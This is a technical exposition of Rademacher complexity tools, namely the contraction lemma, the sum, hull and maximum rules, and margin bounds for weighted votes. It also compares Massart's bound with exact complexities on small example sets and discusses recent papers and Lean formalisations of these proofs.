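The older form is still in use. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) states the principle with the factor 2L and the condition at zero. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), on training language models from human judgements, keeps the condition but drops the 2. This is harmless, because the one-sided form does not need the condition. Readers comparing bounds from different papers should still check which definition of complexity each one uses, because a factor of 2 that comes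 only from the definition may look like a mathematical improvement.

### Lipschitz constants of common losses

Suppose a model h gives each input x a real score h(x), and the label y is +1 or −1. The sign of the score is the predicted label, so the prediction is right when y·h(x) is positive. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·h(x)), and logistic regression uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·h(x))). As functions of the score, both losses have slopes between −1 and 1, so they are 1-Lipschitz and, by the contraction lemma, the loss class is at most as complex as the class of scores. The logistic loss is sometimes written with a base-2 logarithm so that it equals 1 at a score of zero, which raises its Lipschitz constant to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

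The lemma does not need a bounded loss, but the basic generalisation theorem does, and neither of these losses is bounded above. The usual solution is to bound the scores. Meir and Zhang instead replaced boundedness with a condition on the exponential moments of the loss, which allows very large losses if they are rare enough.

The squared loss, (h(x) − y)², is not Lipschitz on the whole real line, because its slope grows without limit. But the lemma needs the Lipschitz property only for scores that the models actually produce on the sample. If all scores lie between −B and B, then for two scores s and t,

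|(s − y)² − (t − y)²| = |s − t| · |s + t − 2y| ≤ 2(B + |y|) · |s − t|.

If the labels also lie between −B and B, the Lipschitz constant of the squared loss is at most 4B. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) likewise uses boundedness to show that the squared loss is Lipschitz.

If all examples must share one L, a single extreme label then makes that L large. Meir and Zhang's version allows a separate constant Lᵢ for each coordinate, and bounds the complexity of φ(A) by that of the set of vectors (L₁a₁, …, Lₙaₙ). *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* needs this version because each of its training examples has its own Lipschitz constant. This can tighten the bound considerably. Suppose the models are linear, h(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, with weight vectors of length at most B and inputs of length at most 1. For fixed signs, the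 best w points in the direction of Σᵢ σᵢLᵢxᵢ, so the supremum is B times the length of that vector. The expected square of this length is at most L₁² + … + Lₙ², because the cross terms average to zero. The complexity of the losses is therefore at most B/√n times the root mean square of the constants. With 10,000 examples, one constant of 100 and the rest equal to 1, the root mean square is about 1.4, while the simpler version of the lemma would use 100.

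### From the zero-one loss to the ramp loss

The zero-one loss jumps at a score of zero, so it is not Lipschitz for any constant L. Translation and scaling handle this loss when classifiers output +1 or −1, but not when they output real-valued scores, because converting a score to a label introduces the jump.

The usual remedy is to replace the jump by a slope. For a margin θ > 0, the ramp loss, also called the margin loss, is a function of u = y·h(x). It equals 1 if u ≤ 0, falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as u goes from 0 to θ, and equals 0 if u > θ. It is 1/θ-Lipschitz. It is never below the zero-one loss, so its expected value is at least the true error rate. And it is at most 1 for examples with a margin of at most θ and 0 for the others, so its training average is at most the margin error τ, the fraction of training points whose margin is at most θ. With the contraction lemma and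 the basic theorem, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class H satisfies

error rate of h ≤ τ + (2/θ) · Rₙ(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For the linear models above, with all Lᵢ equal to 1, Rₙ(H) is at most B/√n, so the middle term is at most 2B/(θ√n). With B = 10, θ = 1 and 10,000 examples, this equals 0.2. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for a model with a million features. Bandeira and colleagues prove this result with 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) as the last term, which comes from the empirical version of the theorem. The smaller last term used here is valid because B/√n bounds the complexity on every sample, and therefore the average over samples.

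A larger θ makes the ramp less steep, but more training points then count as margin errors. Only the ratio of θ to the size of the scores matters, since doubling both θ and every score leaves the bound unchanged. The bound holds for a θ fixed in advance. To choose the best θ after seeing the data, we need a bound that covers many values at once, which adds a small term. The ramp has slope 1/θ between 0 and θ and is flat elsewhere. Much of the slack arises because the lemma multiplies the whole complexity by 1/θ, even if hardly any scores fall in the sloping part.

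A jump in the loss can also be handled without a ramp. *Learning Algorithms for Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2013) studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price, whichever is higher. If the bids are 5 and 3 dollars, a reserve of 2 earns the seller 3, a reserve of 4.90 earns 4.90, and a reserve of 5.10 earns nothing because no bid reaches it. The model predicts a reserve price from features of the auction, and the loss is the negative of the revenue, so the loss jumps from −5 to 0 when the reserve passes 5.

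Mohri and Muñoz Medina split the loss into two parts. The first is the loss without the jump, which stays at −5 for any reserve above 5. It is 1-Lipschitz, so by the contraction lemma its complexity is at most Rₙ(H). The second part is the jump itself, which is 5 when the reserve exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. Here the contraction lemma removes the size of the jump, at the price of a factor M, the largest possible bid. What remains is a yes-or-no question about each auction, to which Massart's lemma applies. The complexity of the two parts together is at most

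Rₙ(H) + M√( 2d ln(en/d) / n ),

where d is the pseudo-dimension of H. Unlike the margin bound, this result applies to the actual revenue and needs no parameter θ.

### What the functions may depend on

In the auction example, each φᵢ depends on the bids in the i-th auction, which is allowed because the sample stays fixed while the proof averages over signs. For the same reason, φᵢ can depend on the i-th label, as it does in all the losses above. Sutherland points out that the Lipschitz constant may then depend on the labels in the sample.

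The functions must not depend on the model. If each model could have its own constant functions, the lemma's bound would be 0, because constant functions have Lipschitz constant 0. But 2ⁿ models with suitable constants could produce all 2ⁿ sign vectors, which have complexity 1. If training also adjusts a parameter of the loss, such as θ, the proof must either treat the parameter as part of the model or cover all its possible values separately.

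Each φᵢ must also take a single real number as input. A classifier that chooses among K categories usually produces K scores, and its loss depends on all of them. Maurer extends the lemma to this case with an extra factor of √2 and a separate random sign for every score. *On a contraction property of Bernoulli canonical processes* (Bednorz and Martynek, 2018) allows each φᵢ to depend on the whole vector a and does not require it to be a contraction, as long as φ as a whole satisfies a weaker condition on distances after we set aside a limited number of coordinates. The resulting bound includes an unspecified constant factor.

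The vectors in A must be fixed before the signs are drawn, as in Massart's lemma. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time and may depend on earlier events, so the corresponding complexity measure lets later inputs depend on earlier signs. The contraction inequality for this setting in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) has logarithmic factors that the classical lemma does not have.

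### Talagrand's concentration inequality

The contraction lemma is easy to confuse with what learning theorists usually call Talagrand's concentration inequality, which appears in many of the same proofs. The concentration inequality bounds the probability that the supremum of an empirical process, such as the largest generalisation gap in a class, lies far above its expected value. *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (Ledoux, 2019) reviews four of Talagrand's most celebrated inequalities, including this one but not the contraction lemma.

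Talagrand's concentration inequality plays the same role in a generalisation proof as McDiarmid's inequality does in the basic theorem. McDiarmid's inequality uses only the range of the losses, whereas Talagrand's also uses their variance, and so gives a smaller deviation term when the losses vary little. The contraction lemma compares two expected values with the sample held fixed, and contains no probability statement. *Local Rademacher complexities* uses both results and lists them separately in its appendix, giving the concentration inequality in a version due to Olivier Bousquet and crediting the contraction property to Ledoux and Talagrand.

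## Combining the two lemmas with the sum rules

Many models combine simpler ones. For example, a boosted classifier takes a weighted vote over many weak classifiers, and a network may return the larger of two scores. Monotonicity, scaling and translation don't cover such combinations, so proofs also need rules for sums, averages, maxima and products.

### Sums and averages

Let A + B be the set of all sums a + b, where a comes from A and b from B, and we choose the two independently. In the one-sided form,

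R(A + B) = R(A) + R(B).

For fixed signs, the signed sum of a + b is the signed sum of a plus the signed sum of b. Since any a can be paired with any b, the largest signed sum of a + b is the largest signed sum of a plus the largest signed sum of b. Averaging over the signs gives the rule.

In the absolute form, the sum rule is only an inequality, R_abs(A + B) ≤ R_abs(A) + R_abs(B), because the two parts can have opposite signs and cancel. For example, if A = {v} and B = {−v} with v nonzero, then A + B = {0}, so the left side is 0 while the right side is positive.

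Averages are even cheaper. The convex hull of A, written conv(A), is the set of all weighted averages of vectors in A, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Its complexity is the same as that of A:

R(conv(A)) = R(A).

For fixed signs, the signed sum of a weighted average of vectors in A is the same weighted average of their signed sums, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The convex hull also contains A, so the two suprema are equal for every sign pattern. The same argument works in the absolute form.

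Krishnamurthy's 2017 lecture notes apply this rule to regression. Suppose we want the best linear model with at most s nonzero weights and a weight vector of length at most 1. Finding it is NP-hard. If we keep the length limit but, instead of limiting the number of nonzero weights, require their absolute values to add up to at most √s, the optimisation problem becomes convex and therefore tractable. The relaxed set of weight vectors contains the convex hull of the sparse ones and fits inside a copy of that hull twice as large. By monotonicity, scaling and the hull rule, the relaxation at most doubles the complexity.

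### Maxima and products

Let max(A, B) be the set of vectors we get by taking, in each coordinate, the larger of aᵢ and bᵢ. For any two numbers,

max(s, t) = (s + t + |s − t|) / 2.

The sum rule bounds the complexity of the first part, (a + b)/2, by half of R(A) + R(B). The second part is the absolute value of a − b, divided by 2. This is where contraction enters: the absolute value is 1-Lipschitz, so we can drop it, and the differences a − b have complexity R(A) + R(B) because flipping the sign of B changes nothing. Adding the two halves gives

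R(max(A, B)) ≤ R(A) + R(B).

The rule can hold with equality, for example when all entries are non-negative, the vectors in A are zero on the second half of the examples, and the vectors in B are zero on the first half, because then max(a, b) = a + b. For the highest of K scores, applying the rule repeatedly bounds the complexity by the sum of the K individual complexities, although sharper theorems give bounds that grow more slowly with K.

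Products follow from squares, since

st = ((s + t)² − (s − t)²) / 4.

Suppose all entries of the vectors in A and B lie between −1 and 1. Then s + t and s − t lie between −2 and 2, where the square is 4-Lipschitz. Contraction and the sum rule bound the complexity of each square by 4(R(A) + R(B)), and dividing by 4 and adding the two gives

R(A·B) ≤ 2(R(A) + R(B)),

where A·B is the set of coordinatewise products.

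If the entries of A lie between −100 and 100, dividing them by 100 first and multiplying the final bound by 100 can give a smaller bound. The result is 2(R(A) + 100·R(B)). Without this rescaling, the square is applied on the interval from −101 to 101, and the bound is 101(R(A) + R(B)). With R(A) = 1 and R(B) = 0.01, the rescaled bound is 4 and the other is about 102.

For classifiers with values ±1, the product st is 1 where the two agree and −1 where they differ, so it equals |s + t| − 1. Subtracting 1 leaves the complexity unchanged, and by the contraction lemma, taking the absolute value does not increase it. The complexity of the products is therefore at most that of the sums, R(A) + R(B), which is half the bound from the general rule for products.

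### The standard proof for weighted votes

Let h₁, …, h_N be base classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, fixed before seeing the data. A weighted vote is a function

f(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_N h_N(x),

with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and its predicted label is the sign of f(x). Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost produce votes of this kind, once we rescale the weights. The margin y·f(x) is the total weight of the classifiers that are right minus the total weight of those that are wrong, so a margin of 0.2 means that 60% of the weight is on the correct label.

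There are infinitely many votes, even with only two base classifiers. The proof nevertheless takes just three steps.

1. Apply the ramp-loss margin bound to the class of votes. It already combines the generalisation theorem with contraction, and leaves only the expected complexity of the votes, multiplied by 2/θ, to bound.
2. On any sample, the output vectors of the votes form the convex hull of the N output vectors of the base classifiers. The hull rule replaces the infinite set by those N vectors.
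3. Each of them has length √n, so Massart's lemma bounds their complexity by √(2 ln N / n). This holds for every sample, and so also on average.

Together, with probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted vote satisfies

error rate ≤ τ + (2/θ)·√(2 ln N / n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With N = 1,000 base classifiers, n = 10,000 examples, θ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity of the base classifiers by 0.037, and passing to votes doesn't increase it. Contraction multiplies this by 1/θ = 5 and symmetrisation by another 2, which makes the middle term 0.37. The last term, from McDiarmid's inequality, is 0.012. The bound is therefore below 1/2 only if fewer than about 11.6% of the training points have a margin of 0.2 or less. Reducing the middle term to 0.05 would take about 550,000 examples.

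This guarantee is weak, but the bound from counting labellings is weaker. The votes are linear classifiers in 1,000 dimensions, so their VC dimension is at most 1,000, and the Sauer–Shelah and Massart lemmas then bound the gap between true and training error by 0.81. With a million base classifiers, the VC bound is vacuous, while the middle term of the margin bound rises only to 0.53, because the hull rule leaves N inside the logarithm.

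There can also be infinitely many base classifiers. Suppose each one predicts +1 above some threshold on one of 100 features. On 10,000 examples they produce at most about a million different labellings, so the middle term is again 0.53. If the votes can have negative weights, with absolute values adding up to at most 1, the base class must also include the negative of each classifier. This replaces N by 2N and raises 0.37 to 0.39.

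This recipe comes from two 2002 papers. Koltchinskii and Panchenko, in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, used symmetrisation and contraction to bound the error of votes and other combined classifiers by their margins. Robert Schapire and colleagues' 1998 margin bound for votes had an extra factor of order √(ln n), which is about 3 for 10,000 examples. Bartlett and Mendelson collected the rules for sums, convex hulls and Lipschitz functions, in the absolute form, and applied them to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines. Later work has improved on the voting bound, especially when the margin error is small.

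### When the sum rule is loose

The sum rule is an equality only if we can choose a and b independently. Often a single parameter fixes both. The possible sums then form a subset of A + B, so by monotonicity R(A) + R(B) is still an upper bound, but it may be loose.

Suppose b = ca for a fixed number c. The true complexity of the sums is |1 + c|·R(A), while the rule gives (1 + |c|)·R(A). The rule is therefore exact when c is positive and overestimates the complexity when c is negative, because a and b then cancel at least partly. In the extreme case b = −a, every sum is the zero vector, so the true complexity is 0 while the rule gives 2R(A).

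The maximum rule contains such a case. If all entries of the vectors in A are negative, max(a, 0) is always zero. The proof, however, splits it into a/2 and |a|/2 and bounds the two terms separately. The terms cancel here because |a|/2 = −a/2, but the rule still gives the bound R(A).

The auction bound of Mohri and Muñoz Medina has the same weakness, because one predicted reserve price determines both parts of the loss. The last step of symmetrisation also takes separate suprema over two terms that share the same f, but this loosens the bound by at most a small constant factor.

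A crude rule can also give a loose bound for a union of classes. *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) studies formulas built as trees, in which a formula of depth d applies one of K base functions to two formulas of depth d − 1. We can choose the two smaller formulas independently, so the sum rule is exact and gives a factor of 2. Maurer's version of contraction for functions of two inputs contributes a factor of √2 times the Lipschitz constant, and taking the union over the base functions contributes a factor of K. With K = 10 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, each level multiplies the bound by about 28.

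We can avoid the factor K if the outputs lie between −1 and 1. Let Z_k be the largest signed sum over the formulas that have the k-th base function at the top. Changing one sign changes Z_k by at most 2, so the argument behind McDiarmid's inequality gives the same bound on the exponential moments of Z_k around its mean as Massart's proof uses for a single signed sum. We can therefore repeat Massart's proof with Z₁, …, Z_K in place of the individual signed sums. The complexity of the union is then at most the largest of the K complexities plus √(2 ln K / n). With K = 10 and 10,000 examples, this adds at most about 0.021 to the largest complexity instead of multiplying it by 10.

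### A grid instead of contraction

Contraction multiplies the whole complexity by the Lipschitz constant L, which is expensive for a steep loss. Models with few parameters allow another route, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* uses for neural networks. Choose a finite grid of N models such that every model in the class has, on every training example, an output within ε of some grid model's output. Replacing a model by its grid neighbour changes each loss by at most Lε. For losses between 0 and 1, Massart's lemma on the grid gives

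complexity of the loss class ≤ √(2 ln N / n) + Lε.

The Lipschitz constant now multiplies only ε, and we can make ε small at little cost because N appears inside a logarithm.

For linear models with 10 weights, 10,000 examples and a very steep ramp (θ = 0.01), where weight vectors and inputs have length at most 1, contraction gives a complexity term of 2/(θ√n) = 2, which is vacuous. A grid with ε = 0.0001 needs at most (1 + 2/ε)¹⁰ models, so ln N is about 99 and the complexity term, including the factor 2 from symmetrisation, is 0.30.

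At θ = 0.2, contraction instead gives the smaller bound, 0.1 compared with about 0.26 for a grid. Contraction is also better for models with many weights, because ln N grows in proportion to the number of weights and the contraction bound does not depend on that number.

### The recipe in papers of 2025 and 2026

Recent applications mostly keep the structure of the proof and replace the last step. One example concerns graph neural networks, whose inputs are graphs such as molecules. A standard network of this type gives two graphs the same output if they end up with the same collection of colours under the Weisfeiler–Leman test, which repeatedly recolours each node according to the colours of its neighbours. In *Rademacher Meets Colors*, Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025) take the empirical version of the generalisation theorem with its usual constants and use contraction to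 write the complexity term as 2γR(F∘S), where γ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. They then show that R(F∘S) is at most √(p/n) if outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the sample contains p different colourings.

The hull rule and Massart's lemma give this result up to a constant factor. Functions that are constant on each of p groups, with values between −1 and 1, form the convex hull of 2ᵖ sign vectors, so the complexity is at most √(2p ln 2 / n), or 1.18√(p/n). A direct calculation improves this to √(p/n). For given signs, the best function takes the sign of each group's total as its value on that group, and the expected absolute value of a total is at most the square root of the group's size. With 10,000 graphs, 100 colourings, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.24. If every graph has its own colouring, the bound on the complexity is 1, which is trivial.

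Carrasco and colleagues' theorem shows that the generalisation bound gets worse for networks that can distinguish more graphs. This is weaker than their conclusion that such networks generalise worse, because the bound covers every function that is constant on the colour groups, and a network of fixed size may be able to produce far fewer. They leave experiments on how well the bound matches real networks to future work.

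Constants are harder to compare in work on sparse attention, where each position attends to only M of L positions. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, analyse a simplified model whose attention weights do not depend on the input. They assume a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1. Their complexity term grows roughly like √(M ln(L/M) / n), but it includes an unspecified constant, so the bound cannot be evaluated numerically. Their last term is √(8 ln(2/δ)/n), which is 0.054 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, compared with 0.012 in the voting bound.

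For a stack of H layers, Fan and Tan multiply the complexity by the (H − 1)-th power of one layer's Lipschitz constant, citing Ledoux and Talagrand's contraction inequality. But that inequality concerns Lipschitz functions applied to a model's output, whereas these layers change the final model's input. The step is not valid in general. If all the inputs to a class of linear models are zero, the complexity is zero. Shifting every input by the same nonzero vector is a 1-Lipschitz map, but it gives the models nonzero outputs and makes the complexity positive. An attention layer without a constant term maps zero to zero, which rules out this particular example, but the claim for stacked layers still needs its own proof.

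### Machine-checked versions

Written versions of these proofs often contain small errors. For example, *Rademacher Bounds and Rademacher Calculus* (Livni, 2017) bounds the absolute form for a finite class of N functions with values between −1 and 1 by √(2 ln N / n), which should have 2N in place of N. Livni warns that the notes have not had the scrutiny of a formal publication.

A proof in Lean cannot contain a gap of this kind. Sonoda and colleagues used Lean to check the part of the argument that leads from a sample to a guarantee, including symmetrisation, Hoeffding's lemma and McDiarmid's inequality. They have since added part of the contraction step. The current description of their library, FoML's *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, lists a contraction theorem for finite classes of models, with broader classes as a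 future extension. The latest release on the FoML (2026) package page is dated September 24, 2026.

The votes form an infinite class, so the finite theorem does not directly cover the contraction step of the voting proof. For each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, however, we can pick one vote whose signed sum of ramp losses is within ε of the supremum. Contraction holds for this finite set of at most 2ⁿ votes, and letting ε go to zero gives the result for all votes.

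The library also contains Massart's lemma and complete generalisation bounds for linear models whose weights have a bounded sum of absolute values. The proof of these bounds parallels the one for votes, with the d input features and their negatives in place of the base classifiers. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 and every feature lies between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most √(2 ln(2d) / n).

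FormalSLT (2026), a separate Lean library by Robert Sneiderman, lists symmetrisation, Massart bounds, contraction and a version of the Sauer–Shelah lemma among its checked results. StatsMLlib merges material from FoML and another library, and its selected results include symmetrisation and Massart's lemma but not contraction.

A computer check can show that a bound is correct without showing that it is tight. *AI4SLT* (2026) objects that the analysis by Sonoda and colleagues controls the gap over the whole class, "leading to loose rates and limited applications". It formalises in Lean both chaining and localised bounds, which measure the complexity of only the models close to the best one.

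## Exact values on small sets compared with the bounds

A proof's steps show where a bound can be loose, but how loose it is depends on the set of vectors. For some sets we can compute the Rademacher complexity exactly and compare it with the bound. Most of the sets below are artificial, chosen so that one feature of the set or one step of the proof causes most of the slack. These examples show that slack of a certain size can occur, but they aren't evidence that it is typical.

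### Two vectors

The set {(1, 1), (−1, −1)}, the outputs of the two constant classifiers on two points, has complexity 0.5. Massart's lemma, with N = 2 and r = √2, gives an upper bound of 0.83.

The excess comes from three steps in the proof, evaluated here at the λ the proof chooses. Jensen's inequality raises the value from the exact 0.5 to 0.69, because the larger of the two signed sums is sometimes 0 and sometimes 2. Replacing the maximum by a sum raises it to 0.79, and the inequality for cosh raises it to 0.83. Adding coordinates narrows the relative gap only slightly. For the vector of n ones and its negative, the complexity approaches 0.80/√n as n grows, while the bound is 1.18/√n.

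By contrast, Jensen's inequality holds with equality for the set of all 2ⁿ sign vectors, which has a complexity of 1 and a bound of 1.18.

The pair (10, 10) and (10, 11) shows how distance from the origin affects the bound. The two signed sums differ only by σ₂, so their maximum is the first sum plus 1 when σ₂ is +1, and the first sum otherwise. The first sum averages to zero, so the complexity is (1/2)·(1/2) = 0.25. The longer vector has length 14.9, and the lemma gives 8.75. For the pair (1000, 1000) and (1000, 1001), the complexity is still 0.25 but the bound is 833. The centred version of the lemma gives 0.29 for both pairs.

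### Independent vectors

The remaining slack in these examples is partly due to the small N. To see what happens as N grows, let N models answer n yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, with n much larger than ln N. For any fixed signs, the N signed sums are independent, and each is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √n. Averaged over the coin tosses, the complexity is then about 1/√n times the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables. Massart's bound is 1/√n times √(2 ln N), so the comparison is between that expected maximum and √(2 ln N).

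DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compute the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables by numerically integrating N·x·φ(x)·Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ over all x, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page comparing ways to compute this quantity, tabulates it for N up to 200.

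| N | Expected maximum | √(2 ln N) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 1.08 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 6.44 | 1.06 |

The difference is larger in sample size than in these ratios, because the number of examples needed to bring the complexity term below a given level grows with the square of the numerator. At N = 1,000, the bound requires about 32% more examples than the exact value does.

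The ratio tends to 1, so √2 is the right constant for large N, but it gets there slowly. According to DasGupta and colleagues' expansion, the expected maximum is approximately

√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + 1.38) / (2√(2 ln N)),

and the subtracted term is still about 0.34 at N = 1,000,000,000. They conclude that people should stop using √(2 ln N) as an estimate of the expected maximum unless N is "fantastically large". That is advice about estimating. As an upper bound √(2 ln N) remains valid, and for independent vectors it is quite a good one.

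At N = 1,000, most of the gap between the exact value of 3.24 and Massart's bound of 3.72 comes from using exponentials. For any number a, the maximum of N variables is at most a plus the sum of the amounts by which individual variables exceed a. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins based an inequality on this fact in 1976, and DasGupta and colleagues use it in their proofs. With the best choice of a, it shows that the expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal variables is at most 3.37, however they depend on one another. Like Massart's argument, this one replaces a maximum by a sum, but it sums the excesses over a instead of the exponentials. So about 0.35 of the 0.48 gap would be present for any set of 1,000 standard normal variables.

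The comparison with normal variables breaks down when the vectors have very few nonzero entries. Suppose each of 10,000 models is wrong on exactly one of 10,000 examples, a different one for each model. Every loss vector then has a single 1, and the largest signed sum is 1 unless all the signs are −1. The complexity is 0.0001 and Massart's bound is 0.00043. The gap comes from bounding each random sign as if it were a normal variable. The largest of 10,000 standard normal variables averages 3.85, while a sign never exceeds 1. Rakhlin (2020), in *Mathematical Statistics*, lecture notes for a course at MIT, gives a close relative of this example, the set of all vectors whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most 1. He notes that it is the worst case, because for any set in n dimensions, switching from signs to normal variables raises the average supremum by at most a factor of order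 √(ln n). Massart's bound is about four times the complexity in the example, but both are so small that the gap would not matter in a generalisation bound.

### Threshold classifiers on a line

Massart's bound tends to be looser when the vectors resemble each other, as they do for threshold classifiers. This time, let a classifier output 1 for inputs up to the threshold and 0 for inputs above it. If the correct label is always 0, a classifier's output equals its zero-one loss. On n distinct points sorted from left to right, the classifiers produce n + 1 vectors, each with k ones followed by n − k zeros, for k from 0 to n.

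The signed sum of the k-th vector is σ₁ + … + σ_k, the position after k steps of a random walk that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. The supremum over the class is therefore the highest point M that the walk reaches in n steps, and the complexity is E[M]/n.

The reflection principle gives the distribution of M, and Zitkovic (2014), in *The Simple Random Walk*, proves it by counting paths. Pick a level l ≥ 1, and consider a walk that reaches l but finishes below it. Reverse every step after the first visit to l. The new walk finishes as far above l as the old one finished below it, and reversing the same steps again restores the old walk. So exactly as many walks reach l and finish below it as finish above it. Since all walks are equally likely, with X the final position,

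P(M ≥ l) = P(X ≥ l) + P(X > l).

Adding this up over all l ≥ 1 gives

E[M] = E|X| − P(X > 0).

With two steps, for example, the walk's four equally likely paths have maxima 2, 1, 0 and 0, which average 3/4, and the formula gives 1 − 1/4. For large n, E|X| is close to √(2n/π) and P(X > 0) is just under 1/2. This agrees with the result in *Precise Asymptotics for a Random Walker's Maximum* (Comtet and Majumdar, 2005) that the expected maximum is √(2n/π) − 1/2 plus a term that vanishes as n grows.

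With n = 10,000 the expected maximum is 79.3, so the complexity is 0.0079. Massart's lemma, with r = 100 and N = 10,001, gives a bound of 0.043. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry lowers the bound to 0.021, which is still 2.7 times the true value.

| n | Exact complexity | Massart | Massart, centred | Massart ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0079 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 5.4 |
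| 1,000,000 | 0.00080 | 0.0053 | 0.0026 | 6.6 |

For large n, the bound is about √(2 ln n / n) and the complexity is about √(2/(πn)), so their ratio is about √(π ln n). Centring halves the ratio but doesn't stop it growing, so no constant factor can make the bound match the complexity for this class. The growth is slow, though, and with a trillion examples the ratio before centring would be only about 9.3.

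The table of normal maxima helps to explain the loss. After centring, all 10,001 vectors have length 50, so each signed sum has a standard deviation of 50. Their expected maximum of 79.3 is 1.59 standard deviations, the same as for 11 independent normal variables. The lemma's bound uses the full count of 10,001 vectors, but the class can fit noise only about as well as 11 unrelated classifiers. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) describes how chaining removes the factor √(ln n) by applying Massart's lemma to the differences between successive approximations.

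Thresholds also allow a check on symmetrisation, because statisticians have studied the largest generalisation gap in this class since the 1930s. When all labels are 0, this gap is the largest amount by which the true proportion of inputs below some point exceeds the proportion in the sample. Rakhlin points out that it is of order 1/√n. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, a classical limit theorem puts its average near 0.63/√n, or 0.0063 for 10,000 examples. Symmetrisation bounds that average by twice the complexity, 0.016, and the uncentred form of Massart's lemma then bounds this by 0.086. The first step loses a factor of 2.5 and the second a factor of 5.4, so the final bound is almost 14 times too large. A longer proof may lose more, for example by applying the sum rule to two terms that depend on the same parameter.

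### Contraction on sets with free coordinates

The contraction lemma is easiest to test on sets in which every coordinate varies independently of the others. The maximising vector then takes the largest available value wherever the sign is +1 and the smallest wherever it is −1. A coordinate with values from s to t therefore contributes (t − s)/2 on average, so the complexity is half the average width of the coordinates.

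If φ is the identity, A doesn't change and the contraction lemma holds with equality. At the other extreme, let A be the set of all sign vectors and let φ be the absolute value. A has complexity 1, so the lemma's bound is 1. But φ sends both −1 and 1 to 1, which leaves a single vector with complexity 0. The absolute value has slope −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero, but its fall between −1 and 0 cancels its rise between 0 and 1. The bound doesn't account for this cancellation because it depends only on the maximum steepness of φ.

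For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), the contraction bound can be loose because the loss is constant for t ≥ 1. Suppose nine tenths of the coordinates range independently over {5, 7} and the rest over {−1, 1}. Each coordinate's two values differ by 2, so the scores have Rademacher complexity 1. Since the hinge loss is 1-Lipschitz, Talagrand's lemma bounds the complexity of the losses by 1. But the loss is 0 at both 5 and 7, so only the remaining tenth of the coordinates contribute, with losses of 2 and 0, and the true complexity is 0.1.

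The contraction lemma uses the loss's steepest slope at every point, even where the loss is flat. In this example, Meir and Zhang's version fixes this by using a separate Lipschitz constant for each coordinate. The hinge loss is constant on {5, 7}, so its Lipschitz constant there is 0, and the bound becomes exactly 0.1.

Separate constants no longer help if the scores on the same example lie partly on the slope and partly on the flat stretch. Let every coordinate range over {0, 1, 7}, so that the scores have complexity 3.5. The losses are 1, 0 and 0, with complexity 0.5. The Lipschitz constant on each coordinate is 1 because of the step from 0 to 1, so the bound is 3.5, seven times too large. Cutting off all scores at 1 before applying the lemma changes none of the losses and gives the right answer, 0.5. In a real proof, however, we would then need to bound the complexity of the cut-off scores,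 and the usual way to do that is the contraction lemma, which gives 3.5 again.

The contraction lemma's bound can be even looser when the ramp is steep. Suppose the ramp loss has θ = 0.1, all labels are +1, and every score ranges freely between −1 and 1. The scores have complexity 1, which the lemma multiplies by 1/θ to give a bound of 10. The losses range freely between 0 and 1, so their complexity is only 1/2. If the scores instead range freely between 0 and 0.1, where the ramp is sloping, their complexity is 0.05 and the lemma gives 0.5, which is exact. The bound for the same loss function can therefore be exact or 20 times too large, depending on where the scores lie.

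Free coordinates are an extreme assumption, because real models usually cannot change their score on one example without affecting the others. At the opposite extreme is a model with a single weight w between −7 and 7 that gives every example the score w, with all labels +1. If S is the sum of the signs, the largest signed sum of scores is 7|S|. The hinge losses run from 0 to 8, so their largest signed sum is 8S when S is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of the first quantity is 1.75 times the average of the second. The loss is still flat from 1 to 7, but the lemma's bound is now loose by a factor of only 1.75 instead of 7, and the factor would stay below 2 even with much larger weights.

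## Matching lower bounds for large-margin classifiers

Exact calculation can show that a bound overshoots on a particular set of vectors, but this doesn't show that a better proof could give a smaller guarantee for weighted votes, which must cover every data distribution and every collection of N base classifiers. A lower bound limits the possible improvement by constructing a distribution and a class for which, with some fixed probability such as 1/100, the sample admits a model with a small margin error and a larger true error. Any theorem that covers all distributions and all models in the class, fails with a smaller probability, and states its guarantee only in terms of n, N, θ and τ must give a guarantee at least as large as the gap between those two errors.

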